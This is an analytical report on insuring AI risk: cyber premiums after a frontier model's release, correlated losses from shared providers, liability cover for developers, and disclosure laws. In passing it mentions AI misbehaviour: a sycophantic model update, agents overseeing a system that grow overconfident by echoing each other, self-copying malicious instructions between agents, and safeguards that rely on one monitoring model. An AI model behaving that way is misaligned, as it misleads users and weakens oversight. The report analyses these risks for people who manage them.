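| $30 million | 40 | 80 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| $100 million | 7 | 14 | $0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| $300 million | 3 | 6 | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| All events | 50 | 100 | $2.8 million | $5.6 million |

If event rates double, the expected loss also doubles, but the chance of two or more events in a year nearly quadruples, from 0.12% to 0.47%. That could hurt an insurer whose reinsurance pays for only one event a year. Doubling is not an extreme assumption, since respondents in GovAI's worm study thought a dangerous new capability would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion attack.

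With both changes, the insurer's expected claims rise from $52.8 million to $68.6 million, which cuts its margin at the old prices from $17 million to $1.4 million. Most of the increase comes from ordinary claims. The catastrophe setting adds only $2.8 million, but it doubles the chance of an event that would cost three years' premiums. It therefore has more influence on how much capital and reinsurance the insurer needs.

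CyberCube also published its model's existing estimates of how far a year's results could depart from plan. The estimated chance is 25% for a 10-point rise in the loss ratio, 10% for a 20-point rise, and in the low single digits for a 30-point rise. The example's 16-point rise falls between the first two. American cyber loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, after the disclosure of a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep and the spread of ransomware for hire. According to CyberCube, insurers recognised the scale of the problem only when the year's accounts came out in early 2020.

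In 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, specialists at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter discussed whether AI calls for new kinds of event in these models or just higher rates. They expected AI to make attacks more frequent and more severe, but did not think it had become a single point of failure, meaning a shared technology whose breakdown disrupts many companies. According to CAS's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, CyberCube and another modeller, Cyence, agreed, because too few companies depended on AI for enough of their revenue.

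Their argument supports raising a frequency setting without changing the list of events. It was stronger in 2025 than it is now because businesses' use of AI has grown so quickly. Matthew Berninger, an analyst at Guy Carpenter's parent company, also cautioned that if an attacker who could manage 10 attacks a week can now manage 100, the insurer's losses may start to look like one large event even though nothing the victims share has failed.

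### Price, terms or reinsurance

The insurer in the example would have to raise prices by 30% to return to its old loss ratio. If its rivals didn't follow, it would lose clients, probably starting with the well-protected ones that other insurers most want. Changing the terms is less conspicuous than raising the price. In October, *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* (Snape, 2026) reported that low premiums may be hiding exclusions and reduced limits for businesses that depend on outside technology.

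Suppose the hospital has a 2% chance each year of losing $3 million because a supplier goes down. Its insurer cuts the premium from $100,000 to $96,000 but lowers the limit for supplier outages from $5 million to $1 million. A price index would show a 4% fall, even though the hospital saves $4,000 and gives up cover worth $40,000 on average.

Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel told Dyson (2026) that cyber cover is "broader than ever." Insurers have also been adding cover for small suppliers that lose business when a large customer shuts down. This is compatible with reports of tightening terms if policies now cover more causes of loss but pay less for some of them.

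Insurers have said more about how they choose clients than about raising prices. Alessandro Lezzi, head of cyber risk at the insurer Beazley, says in Snape's *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* that his company asks clients which models they use, whether those models act as agents, and where people check the work. Tom Draper of the underwriting agency Coalition told Dyson that if attackers use advanced tools to scan companies for flaws, insurers have to do the same when they select risks. Jeff Kulikowski, head of cyber at Westfield Specialty, said the prospect of more incidents was making the firm re-examine its loss forecasts and the kinds of business it takes on.

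An insurer can also pass on the rare losses. Beazley has bought more than $1 billion of protection against cyber events that hit many clients, though Lezzi did not present the purchase as a response to Mythos. There is little sign that reinsurers have become more worried and raised their prices, which insurers would have had to recover from clients. Marsh Re's *Global Specialties 2026 Market Update* (2026) says that buyers of cyber reinsurance have materially more choice. Catastrophe bonds pass rare losses to investors, but S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* found only one new cyber bond of this kind in 2026 up to July, worth $35 million. S&P attributes the lack of them mainly to plentiful, fairly cheap reinsurance.

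### Why a more capable model may not bring more claims

In Insurance Day's *AI, cyber risk and the pace of loss*, Cameron Brown and Daniel Carr of the reinsurer Ariel Re argue that people conflate three things: what a model can do, whether someone intends to use it against a particular target, and whether the attack succeeds and causes harm. They think frontier models mainly affect the first. Criminals have rarely lacked ways into companies, and their difficulty is deciding which are worth the trouble.

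Suppose a model doubles the number of flaws a ransomware gang can exploit, but the gang needs people to negotiate each ransom and has time for only 10% more victims. Claims then become 10% more frequent, and an underwriter who assumed they would double along with the capability would overcharge badly. But the gang might also use AI to negotiate, which would let it take on more victims.

Others doubt how much changed in April. In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, Jim Weiss of the Casualty Actuarial Society looks at a test by the security firm XBOW, which found that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in websites. He notes that the results for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 begin to converge when both models have large budgets. A determined attacker could therefore have bought much of the same ability earlier by spending more. Weiss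 considers the ability to exploit flaws more novel than the ability to find them, and he still suggests that actuaries revisit their frequency assumptions. Lezzi thought cost was holding attackers back for the time being, but that offers little reassurance over a twelve-month policy if the cost keeps falling.

Defenders also have the models, and the insurance chief executive Jim Williamson thinks they have the advantage over attackers, according to Sclafane (2026) in *Mythos Myths*. Brown and Carr see the benefit mainly in new software, whose makers can catch more mistakes before release. The models will do less for a hospital scanner or a factory controller that is hard to update. An insurer whose clients have a lot of old equipment could therefore end up worse off even if security improves on average.

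Brown and Carr expect more incidents, with losses that vary more and cluster in time. Such losses require insurers to hold more capital, so an insurer should charge a higher loading even if it accepts every sceptical argument about the average loss.

### What happened to premiums

Cyber insurance mostly kept getting cheaper for the first two quarters after the announcement. The figures below come from the broker Marsh, whose price index is the most widely quoted and leans towards large clients. They appear in Insurance Journal's *Rates in Review* (2025), Dyson and Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026), The Business Times' *Singapore firms snap up cyber insurance, but coverage gaps persist* (2026) and Financial Express' *India's property insurance rates fall up to 45% amid excess capacity* (2026).

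| Market | Period | Change in cyber rates |
|---|---|---|
| World | Third quarter of 2025 | −6% |
| United States | First quarter of 2026 | Close to flat |
| World | Third quarter of 2026 | −4% |
| United States | Third quarter of 2026 | Flat |
| Asia | Third quarter of 2026 | −6% |
| India, Middle East and Africa | Third quarter of 2026 | −10% |

Mythos probably doesn't explain the slower global decline in cyber insurance prices or the end of price cuts in America. American prices were already close to flat in the quarter before the announcement, and insurers had another reason to stop cutting because the American loss ratio had risen for two years in a row. Price declines also slowed in other types of insurance in the third quarter. The average fall across all commercial insurance eased from 6% to 5%, and the fall in property insurance, which has little to do with hacking, eased from 12%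 to 10%.

Competition explains the direction of prices much better. Serena France-Hayhurst of Marsh told Dyson that insurers were competing for first-time buyers, and that British companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion were getting reductions of 19%, compared with a British average of 7%. Insurers could afford this because they still thought their prices covered the risk. In the last real repricing, by contrast, American cyber prices jumped by 96% in the third quarter of 2021, after the ransomware surge, according to Insurance Insider US's *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3*.

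These averages can't rule out a small effect. If competition alone would have cut prices by 6% and fear of AI added 2%, the index would show the same 4% fall. A better test would compare clients that repair flaws slowly with those that repair them quickly. If insurers were pricing in faster attacks, the slower clients should have received smaller discounts. Marsh reported closer scrutiny of cyber risks linked to AI, but the published averages don't separate clients by repair speed.

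Annual policies also slow insurers' response. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, slightly less than half of the policies in force on 7 April had come up for renewal by the end of September. Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon told a conference in April that the yearly cycle assumes insurers have time to observe and respond, and that past frequency was no longer a sufficient guide (Insurance Times, 2026).

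S&P Global Ratings thinks insurers are more likely to raise prices gradually and stay profitable than to keep undercutting each other until losses force a sudden correction. In the example, if expected claims rose to $68.6 million while prices fell by 4%, the loss ratio would reach about 71%, and the insurer would lose money after expenses.

### The claims that followed

In June, Burgess had not yet seen much sign of AI agents causing claims on a large scale. By November the picture had changed, at least in the number of incidents. Marsh's American and Canadian clients were not alone in reporting more of them:

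- Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notifications in October, and Sompo's claims ran at 2.5 times the average of the previous year, according to The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026).
- In Singapore, the monthly number of reported incidents since September was three times the average for January to August.
- Max Henderson of Kroll told Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, that attacks had risen every month of the year. Kroll sells help to companies that suffer them.

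The rise in notifications is probably real, because Japan and Singapore have different insurers and different sources of data. The cost to insurers is less clear, since a notification may lead to a large payment or to none. Tokio Marine still expected losses to stay within its annual plan, but said it might cap payouts or tighten terms for some clients, so it may change its policy wording before its prices.

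It's also hard to say how many of these incidents involved AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports the insurer Allianz's finding that most insurers aren't set up to track AI-driven claims. Attributing incidents to Mythos Preview in particular would be harder still, because Anthropic restricted access to it and other capable models followed within months. This may not matter much for pricing, because an insurer needs to know how many claims to expect next year, whichever model the attackers use.

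The third-quarter price figures could not reflect the October claims. Renewals on 1 January 2027 will be a much better test of whether insurers respond.

Total cyber claims can rise even as claims per policy fall. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that American insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, up 20%, while the number of policies grew by 33%. Claims per policy therefore fell by about 10%. Premiums grew by only 5.3%, so the average premium per policy fell by about 21%. Because the average premium fell more than claims per policy, the loss ratio could still rise. A change in the mix of policies may explain part of both declines. AM Best describes a distinct market for cyber cover that insurers add to ordinary business policies, and many new policies of that kind, with small premiums and few claims, would pull both averages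 down.

### Whether better selection and monitoring work

A new model should cause smaller losses for any insurers that can pick safer clients or help clients fix flaws in time. S&P Global Ratings thinks insurers' security requirements and prevention services help explain why cyber cover stayed profitable while prices fell. If so, the insurers with the most effective requirements and services should have lower loss ratios than their rivals.

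A low loss ratio in a single year would be weak evidence of skill, because luck alone can produce one. Suppose 20 insurers are equally good at choosing and helping clients, each expects a loss ratio of 60%, and chance moves their results by a standard deviation of 14 points. The five luckiest in any year will average about 43%. Chance can move results that much because a single $10 million claim adds 10 points to the loss ratio of an insurer with $100 million in premiums. Stronger evidence of skill would be the same insurers having low loss ratios year after year.

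A low loss ratio can also come from high prices. An insurer that pays $50 in claims on a $100 premium has a loss ratio of 50%. If it charges $125 for the same cover, the ratio drops to 40%, even though no one's security has improved. An insurer that covers only well-protected hospitals also reduces its own losses, but it leaves the other hospitals to its rivals and the total number of attacks stays the same.

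This last point bears on whether insurers' pricing makes clients safer, which Schwarcz and Wolff question. Insurance may even make clients less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose faster repairs would cost the hospital $30,000 a year and cut its expected losses by $50,000. If its insurer pays 80% of any loss, the hospital itself saves only $10,000, so it has no financial reason to make the repairs unless the insurer offers a discount of more than $20,000.

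*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes a more favourable view of insurers' record, arguing that they have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. It notes that between 2015 and 2017 only about 5% of insurers had loss ratios above 100%, and those ratios rarely went much beyond 130%. But three years is a very short period for judging how insurers price catastrophes. In the invented model above, an insurer had less than a 1% chance of having a $300 million event in three years, so nearly every insurer would have looked competent whether or not it had charged enough to cover one.

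Insurers could test directly whether monitoring reduces claims. Sompo is offering a service from December that watches for vulnerabilities on the internet. If an insurer first gave such a service to a randomly chosen half of its clients, it could compare their claims with those of the other half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly claim rate from 2% to 1.5%, it would need about 10,800 clients in each half. Few insurers have that many similar clients, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

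## Pricing losses that strike many policyholders at once

Choosing careful clients and monitoring them lowers each client's chance of a loss, but a single failure can still hit all of them on the same day. An insurer with 1,000 AI policies, each carrying a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year whether the losses strike separately or together, but it needs more capital if they strike together. The table assumes that the insurer must survive all but the worst year in 200, the usual British and European standard, and that its investors want a 10% return.

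| | Clients fail independently | Three providers, each with a third of the clients | One provider for all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in the worst year in 200 | $19 million | $333 million | $1 billion |
| Capital above the expected loss | $9 million | $323 million | $990 million |
| Annual cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $32.3 million | $99 million |
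| Price per policy before expenses | $10,900 | $42,300 | $109,000 |

In the last two columns, each provider has a 1% chance a year of a failure that hits all its clients. Hardly any firm would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Leung and colleagues also conclude, without doing the calculation, that clients would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case of a provider failure.

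Selling more policies reduces the capital needed per policy only when clients' losses are independent. With 10,000 independent clients, capital per policy falls from $9,000 to about $2,700, but if all 10,000 clients use the same provider, it stays at $990,000. Reinsurance also helps less than usual, because a reinsurer would receive claims from many insurers for the same failure.

The one-in-200 standard can also require no capital against an event that could ruin the insurer. If the single provider had a 0.4% chance of failing in a given year, the worst year in 200 would contain no losses. A supervisor would catch the problem only by asking what the insurer would lose if the provider failed, whatever the probability.

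### What a test of one system leaves out

Testing each client's system separately would give the same result in all three columns. To measure correlation, an evaluator has to run several systems on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

Suppose two firms' AI pension agents each give a seriously wrong answer in 100 of the same 10,000 test conversations. If their errors were independent, both would fail in the same conversation about once. If they fail together 60 times, most of their errors probably have a common cause, such as the model they share. This kind of test can reveal shared weaknesses, but not a future outage or bad update.

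Trout and colleagues write that testers who try to break AI systems overwhelmingly work on single agents. They doubt that more than fifty people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time.

### Where shared losses come from

A model provider can cause many losses at once by changing its model. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because users found it sycophantic. If the update had led firms' agents to agree with customers' mistaken ideas about tax, all those firms would have had the problem in the same week. Retiring a model has a similar effect, because all its users must move to a replacement whose error rate they may not have measured.

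Trout and colleagues point out that providers offer several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups should work well in an outage, when the failure is obvious, but they are much less useful when the model gives wrong answers that look right, because nobody knows to switch.

Policyholders that use different AI models can still share a weakness. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. So far, attacks on weaknesses common to nearly all agents have been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Developers also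 rebuild much of the technology often, which gives a hidden flaw less time to cause claims.

A court ruling that makes it easier to sue over automated advice can cause losses for many policyholders at once, even if they have no technology in common, and a backup model would not protect them. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.

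The least understood source of such losses is interaction between agents that each work roughly as intended. In one experiment, two agents correctly judged the same scam to be fake, but then took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. In early 2023, users posted "evil" replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat online, the chatbot read the posts, and the behaviour became easier to provoke. Neither case cost much. Trout and colleagues think it is too early to estimate how often such feedback loops will cause losses or how large the losses will be, so an insurer that charges for them is mostly guessing at the price.

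### How concentrated is the market?

Trout and colleagues put the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at over 80%. They describe this in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the enterprise API market, where businesses pay to use a provider's models in their own software. The figure probably measures spending, since they cite the same source for growth in business spending on AI.

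Spending is a poor measure of the number of agents or the size of insured losses. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may pay no provider. According to the same report, nobody systematically tracks the percentage of deployed agents that rely on the three providers, which is hard to reconcile with treating 80% as a share of deployments.

The capital an insurer needs depends more on the largest AI provider's share of its clients than on the leading providers' combined share. If three providers each serve 27% of an insurer's 1,000 clients, a failure at one of them costs about $270 million, or $1 million per affected client. If they serve 50%, 20% and 10%, the combined share is almost the same, but a failure at the largest costs $500 million. The insurer can get better figures than the market estimate by asking each client which models, cloud services and tools it uses,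 and whether it has tested its backup.

### Low limits and exclusions

Insurers currently manage these risks with low policy limits and exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues. Halving every limit in the example halves the worst-case loss to $500 million. But clients then get half the cover, and their failures are as correlated as before.

Excluding failures of the upstream model has a much larger effect on price. Suppose that 0.7 percentage points of each client's 1% risk come from the model's shared provider and 0.3 points from the client's own system. A policy covering both still costs about $109,000. If the insurer excludes the provider's failures, the expected loss falls to $3 million and the worst year in 200 costs $8 million. The price drops to an affordable $3,500, but the client keeps 70% of its risk.

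It isn't clear how common these exclusions are. Trout and colleagues describe them as already in use. Leung and colleagues reviewed public documents up to mid-2026 and found that AIUC's product, another AI product and standard cyber policies didn't mention provider failure. They predicted that explicit exclusions would come later. Both could be right, because insurers seldom publish their contracts, and several people behind the first report work for insurers and may have seen unpublished ones. A client can't rely on either account and has to read its own policy.

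### Proving whose system failed

To apply the exclusion, a claims handler has to decide whether the model or the client's own system caused the loss. If a pension firm's AI agent gives wrong tax advice, the model may have invented the answer, or the firm may have supplied an outdated document or instructions that pushed the model to answer when unsure. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the question on the bare model, then checking the firm's training data, documents and instructions. They consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without detailed logs.

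Even with logs, a claims handler may only be able to estimate how likely it is that the model, rather than the firm's own system, caused an error. Suppose the model alone gets the question wrong in 30 of 1,000 reruns and the firm's complete system gets it wrong in 40. The model probably accounts for about three-quarters of the errors. If the handler considers only which cause is more likely, the insurer will reject every claim of this kind, including the quarter that the firm's own system caused. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates.

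The exclusion also gives the client a reason to blame itself, because it gets paid only if the fault was its own, and gives the insurer a reason to blame the provider. If the insurer wins, the client can try to recover the money from the provider, but Leung and colleagues note that providers offer only narrow indemnities because they won't accept open-ended liability for what customers build. For a $40,000 claim, an investigation might cost more than it is worth to either side.

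Insurers and policyholders may also dispute whether many claims count as one loss. Suppose the agent gives 500 customers the same wrong answer and each loses $40,000. The firm pays the first $10,000 of each loss, and the insurer pays at most $100,000 per loss. The insurer owes $15 million if these count as 500 losses and the policy has no lower overall limit, but only $100,000 if they count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. An AI policy could avoid some of these disputes by stating whether errors from the same model version or faulty dataset count together.

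### Would a crude premium restrain a developer?

So far the clients have been businesses that use AI. A developer whose model causes a catastrophe could face far larger claims than any of these businesses, and researchers disagree about whether insurance would make developers safer.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, base their doubts on cyber insurance. Cyber insurers had little data on attacks, and their long client questionnaires missed important technical details, so most set premiums by revenue or industry. Clients that spent more on security often got no discount, which gave them little financial reason to do so. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which protections worked, and competition discouraged them from inspecting clients more closely. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as difficult for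 many AI risks.

Trout accepts much of this but argues that a crude premium still does some good. The argument depends on a distinction between care and activity. A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less, and an insurer that can't observe care can still charge by the mile. A developer whose premium rises as it deploys its models more widely bears some of the cost of a future disaster while it is deciding how fast to expand.

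### A developer that couldn't pay

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It is considering two decisions:

- A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. This would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm.
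- An expansion that brings in $600 million a year and doubles the chance of disaster. This would add $1 billion a year in expected harm.

The developer should buy the safeguard and drop the expansion. The table shows what the developer would do if it cared only about money. In the insured cases, the policy covers all $100 billion and the premium equals the expected loss.

| | Safeguard | Expansion |
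|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Saves $100 million, so it doesn't buy | Costs $200 million, so it expands |
| Premium based only on scale | Saves nothing, so it doesn't buy | Costs $1 billion, so it doesn't expand |
| Premium that also reflects safeguards | Saves $500 million, so it buys | Costs $1 billion, so it doesn't expand |

On these figures, Trout is right about activity, and Schwarcz and Wolff are right about care. The crude premium can even reduce care. If the safeguard cost only $80 million, the uninsured developer would buy it to save $100 million, but the insured one would not.

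Because the crude premium is based on scale, careful and careless developers of the same size also pay the same amount. If a safer rival's expansion earned $600 million and added only $300 million in expected harm, it would be worth allowing, but the premium could still block it.

However, the insurer doesn't have to price the safeguard exactly, because the developer will buy it for any discount above $300 million, or 30% of the premium, and the safeguard actually reduces risk by 50%. Nuclear insurers' premiums already vary by more than 30% after inspections. A convincing safeguard evaluation might justify such a discount. Alternatively, the insurer could refuse to cover a developer without the safeguard, much as cyber insurers require extra login checks. Both approaches need evidence that the safeguard works, and cyber insurers often lacked such evidence for theirs.

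Full cover for $100 billion is unrealistic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's longer article, proposes requiring the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for catastrophic harm. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the limit each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, and doubling the developer's scale might double that premium. The expansion would then add $320–400 million in costs, including a $200 million increase in the developer's own expected loss, but would bring in $600 million. The added premium would make the expansion unprofitable only if the limit were above roughly $4–7 billion.

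Neither a $2 billion policy nor the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to reduce the harm from a disaster from, say, $100 billion to $50 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people, since the company pays nothing for harm beyond the amount that bankrupts it.

A developer in this position wouldn't volunteer for full cover either, since it would pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. Trout therefore wants the law to require cover. The article cites studies of environmental liability which found that companies unable to pay for all the damage they might cause took too little care, and that compulsory insurance could help. These studies are stronger evidence than the example above, though they cover industries whose accidents insurers understood much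 better.

Trout also argues that cyber insurers have kept total claims well below premiums despite crude pricing. That record is less reassuring for losses that strike many policyholders at once, because cyber insurers receive enough claims each year to notice when prices are too low, as they did after the ransomware surge. A catastrophe insurer could charge a tenth of the right price for decades without finding out.

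### Who would carry the largest losses?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects private insurers to stop offering enough cover somewhere above $500 million. Three structures could carry more.

| | Developers' mutual | Catastrophe bond | Price-Anderson-style backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | An insurer that the developers own | Investors, through the return they demand | Insurers for the first layer, and the government for its own |
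| Test evidence it could use | Tests of unreleased models, internal records and near misses | Published results and whatever the issuer discloses | Classified tests, for example of help with biological weapons |
| Who bears the remainder | Victims or taxpayers, once the mutual's money runs out | The insurer or mutual that issued the bond | Taxpayers |

A mutual is a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would pay according to its risk and scale. Because it would also help pay for other developers' accidents, it would have a reason to want those developers inspected. Members could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do, which would help with the shortage of expertise that worries Schwarcz and Wolff.

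The main weakness of a mutual formed by AI developers is its limited size. If five developers each paid in $400 million a year, a $50 billion loss would use up 25 years of contributions. The members are also rivals with secrets to protect. Trout notes that no single member would control the board, but the members could still agree to keep premiums low. If developers won't form a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurers run a joint pool. The insurers would probably charge more than a mutual and be less lenient.

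A catastrophe bond raises the money for a payout in advance. Investors put, say, $200 million into a trust and lose it if a specified event occurs. If that event has a 2% chance a year and investors want 10% on top of ordinary interest, the issuer pays $20 million a year for cover that pays out $4 million a year on average. In return, everyone can see a market price for the risk. If investors wanted 13% after AISI published a worrying result, the increase would show how much they thought the result raised the risk of loss.

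The price would be only as accurate as the investors' information, and Trout and colleagues point out that investors would know far less than the developer. No one has a good trigger for payment either. A bond that pays after a 24-hour outage would cover a harmless outage on a public holiday but not a month of subtly wrong answers from a model. A test score would be a poor trigger because it measures a model's capabilities rather than anyone's losses. Even in cyber insurance, which has had longer to develop triggers, bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover.

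**A government backstop** pays for losses too large for private cover. The American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. If AI were covered the same way, a $50 billion disaster would cost insurers 1% of the total, developers 26% and taxpayers 73%. The industry's share would be harder to raise for AI, because only a handful of frontier developers could split it.

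Only the government could use classified tests to set its charge. It could also give insurers summary scores, but insurers could not check them. It is unclear whether the government would charge enough. Price-Anderson has brought in slightly more than it has cost, but Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

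To keep cover available after a disaster, officials have to agree a government backstop beforehand. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 2001 attacks and quickly limited or withdrew terrorism cover. Many bank loans required that cover, so large construction projects stopped until the government stepped in. Leung and colleagues nevertheless expect a backstop for AI risk to come last, after mutuals and bonds, because no large AI loss has yet forced officials to decide whether to provide one.

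### How good were the nuclear insurers' estimates?

The nuclear record is Trout's main evidence that insurers can price disasters they have hardly ever seen. It rests on two estimates from the 1970s. Insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, and the government estimated one in every 20,000.

The comparison is fair only if both figures count the same kind of event, and Trout's essay doesn't define a "serious incident". Accidents that damage the reactor are much more common than those that also harm people outside the plant, so two people who agree about the risk could still give very different figures.

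Trout judged the insurers' figure to be "the right order of magnitude", which is also a loose standard for a price. If that means within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 40 to 1 in 4,000, and the expected loss on $1 billion of cover would be between $250,000 and $25 million per reactor-year.

When accidents are rare, it takes a long time to settle such a question. If one serious accident occurred in 1,000 reactor-years, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which includes both estimates. Five accidents in 2,000 reactor-years would rule out the government's figure. Even then, the insurers' estimate might have reflected caution rather than better information. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they tend to guess high, and a high guess seems well informed whenever the risk turns out to be greater than officials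 thought.

Trout and colleagues partly credit on-site inspections and the insurers' own engineers. That is plausible, but they infer it from the insurers' practices and don't show that insurers with better inspections made better estimates. Trout is also the lead author of that report, so it isn't independent support. Serious safety incidents at American plants later fell more than tenfold, which may be better evidence that inspections prevent accidents than that they help predict them. But public regulators were inspecting the same plants, so insurers can't take all the credit.

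Inspectors can estimate how often each safeguard fails, but telling whether several will fail together is much harder. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and their chances of failing in a given year are 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If the second always fails when the third does, perhaps because both rely on the same monitoring model, it is 1 in 500. An insurer would face the same problem even if evaluators were embedded at the developer, but it could ask them to switch off the monitoring model in a test and count how many safeguards stopped working.

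## What developers must disclose, to whom and by when

A developer that ran such a test would know more about its own risk than any insurer. Three sets of rules largely determine how much of that knowledge it must share. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

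The EU's rules produce the most detailed evidence, but nearly all of it goes to the AI Office and stays there. The two states make developers publish only a summary for every new frontier model, and they keep incident reports confidential.

### The rules side by side

The table is based on *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA's archive of AI laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). "Authority" means only officials receive the information, and "company" means nobody outside the developer has to receive it.

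| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
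| Risk framework | Public | Public | Authority, plus a public summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Public: a summary, no later than release | Public: a summary, no later than release | Authority: a full report, normally no later than release. Public: a summary, if needed as above |
| Detailed evaluation results | Company | Company | Authority |
| Risk from internal use | Authority: a summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Authority: a summary every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Company until release, then authority: a description of how the developer has used the model |
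| Incident report | Authority: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Authority: 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Authority: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance. Company: the full text, for five years | The same | Authority: none in the model report unless national security law requires them. Public: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
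| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers below the $500 million threshold have fewer duties, and the main penalties in both states apply only to developers above it. A start-up that trains a frontier model must report a serious incident, but neither state's main penalty clause applies if it fails to. Under New York's Act, a court can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, although *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT, describes the fines as starting at that amount.

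*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so an insurer can't assume the AI Office holds the same kind of report on Meta's models as on OpenAI's.

### How little a summary can contain

Neither state prescribes specific tests. A large developer assesses catastrophic risk under its own framework, then publishes summaries of the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It might try to meet this requirement with a sentence or two, for example by saying that the model did not reach its threshold for cyber risk and that an outside firm took part in the testing. An underwriter could not tell from that whether the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts or none of 100, or whether the safeguards were on.

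The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which both states define as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An insurer that covers a customer-service agent's ordinary mistakes, such as wrong advice about pensions, therefore gets almost no relevant information from these laws, however well developers comply.

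Both states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not the law requires the statement. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, and this exemption would probably cover an optimistic reading of ten test runs.

The EU's report on each model would answer most of an underwriter's questions about a score. Signatories have to provide:

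- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, how they scored them, and how they drew out the model's full ability
- comparisons with human performance where possible, and between versions of the model
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the estimated risk with safeguards in place, set against what the model can do when testers push it to its limits
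- the conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold
- how they expect the model to change over the next six months.

The fifth item would be particularly useful to an insurer because it is in effect the developer's own list of reasons to reconsider the price. The random samples are useful too, since a developer can't pick them to make the model look good. But a signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The signatory doesn't have to publish anything if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one that met the code's criteria.

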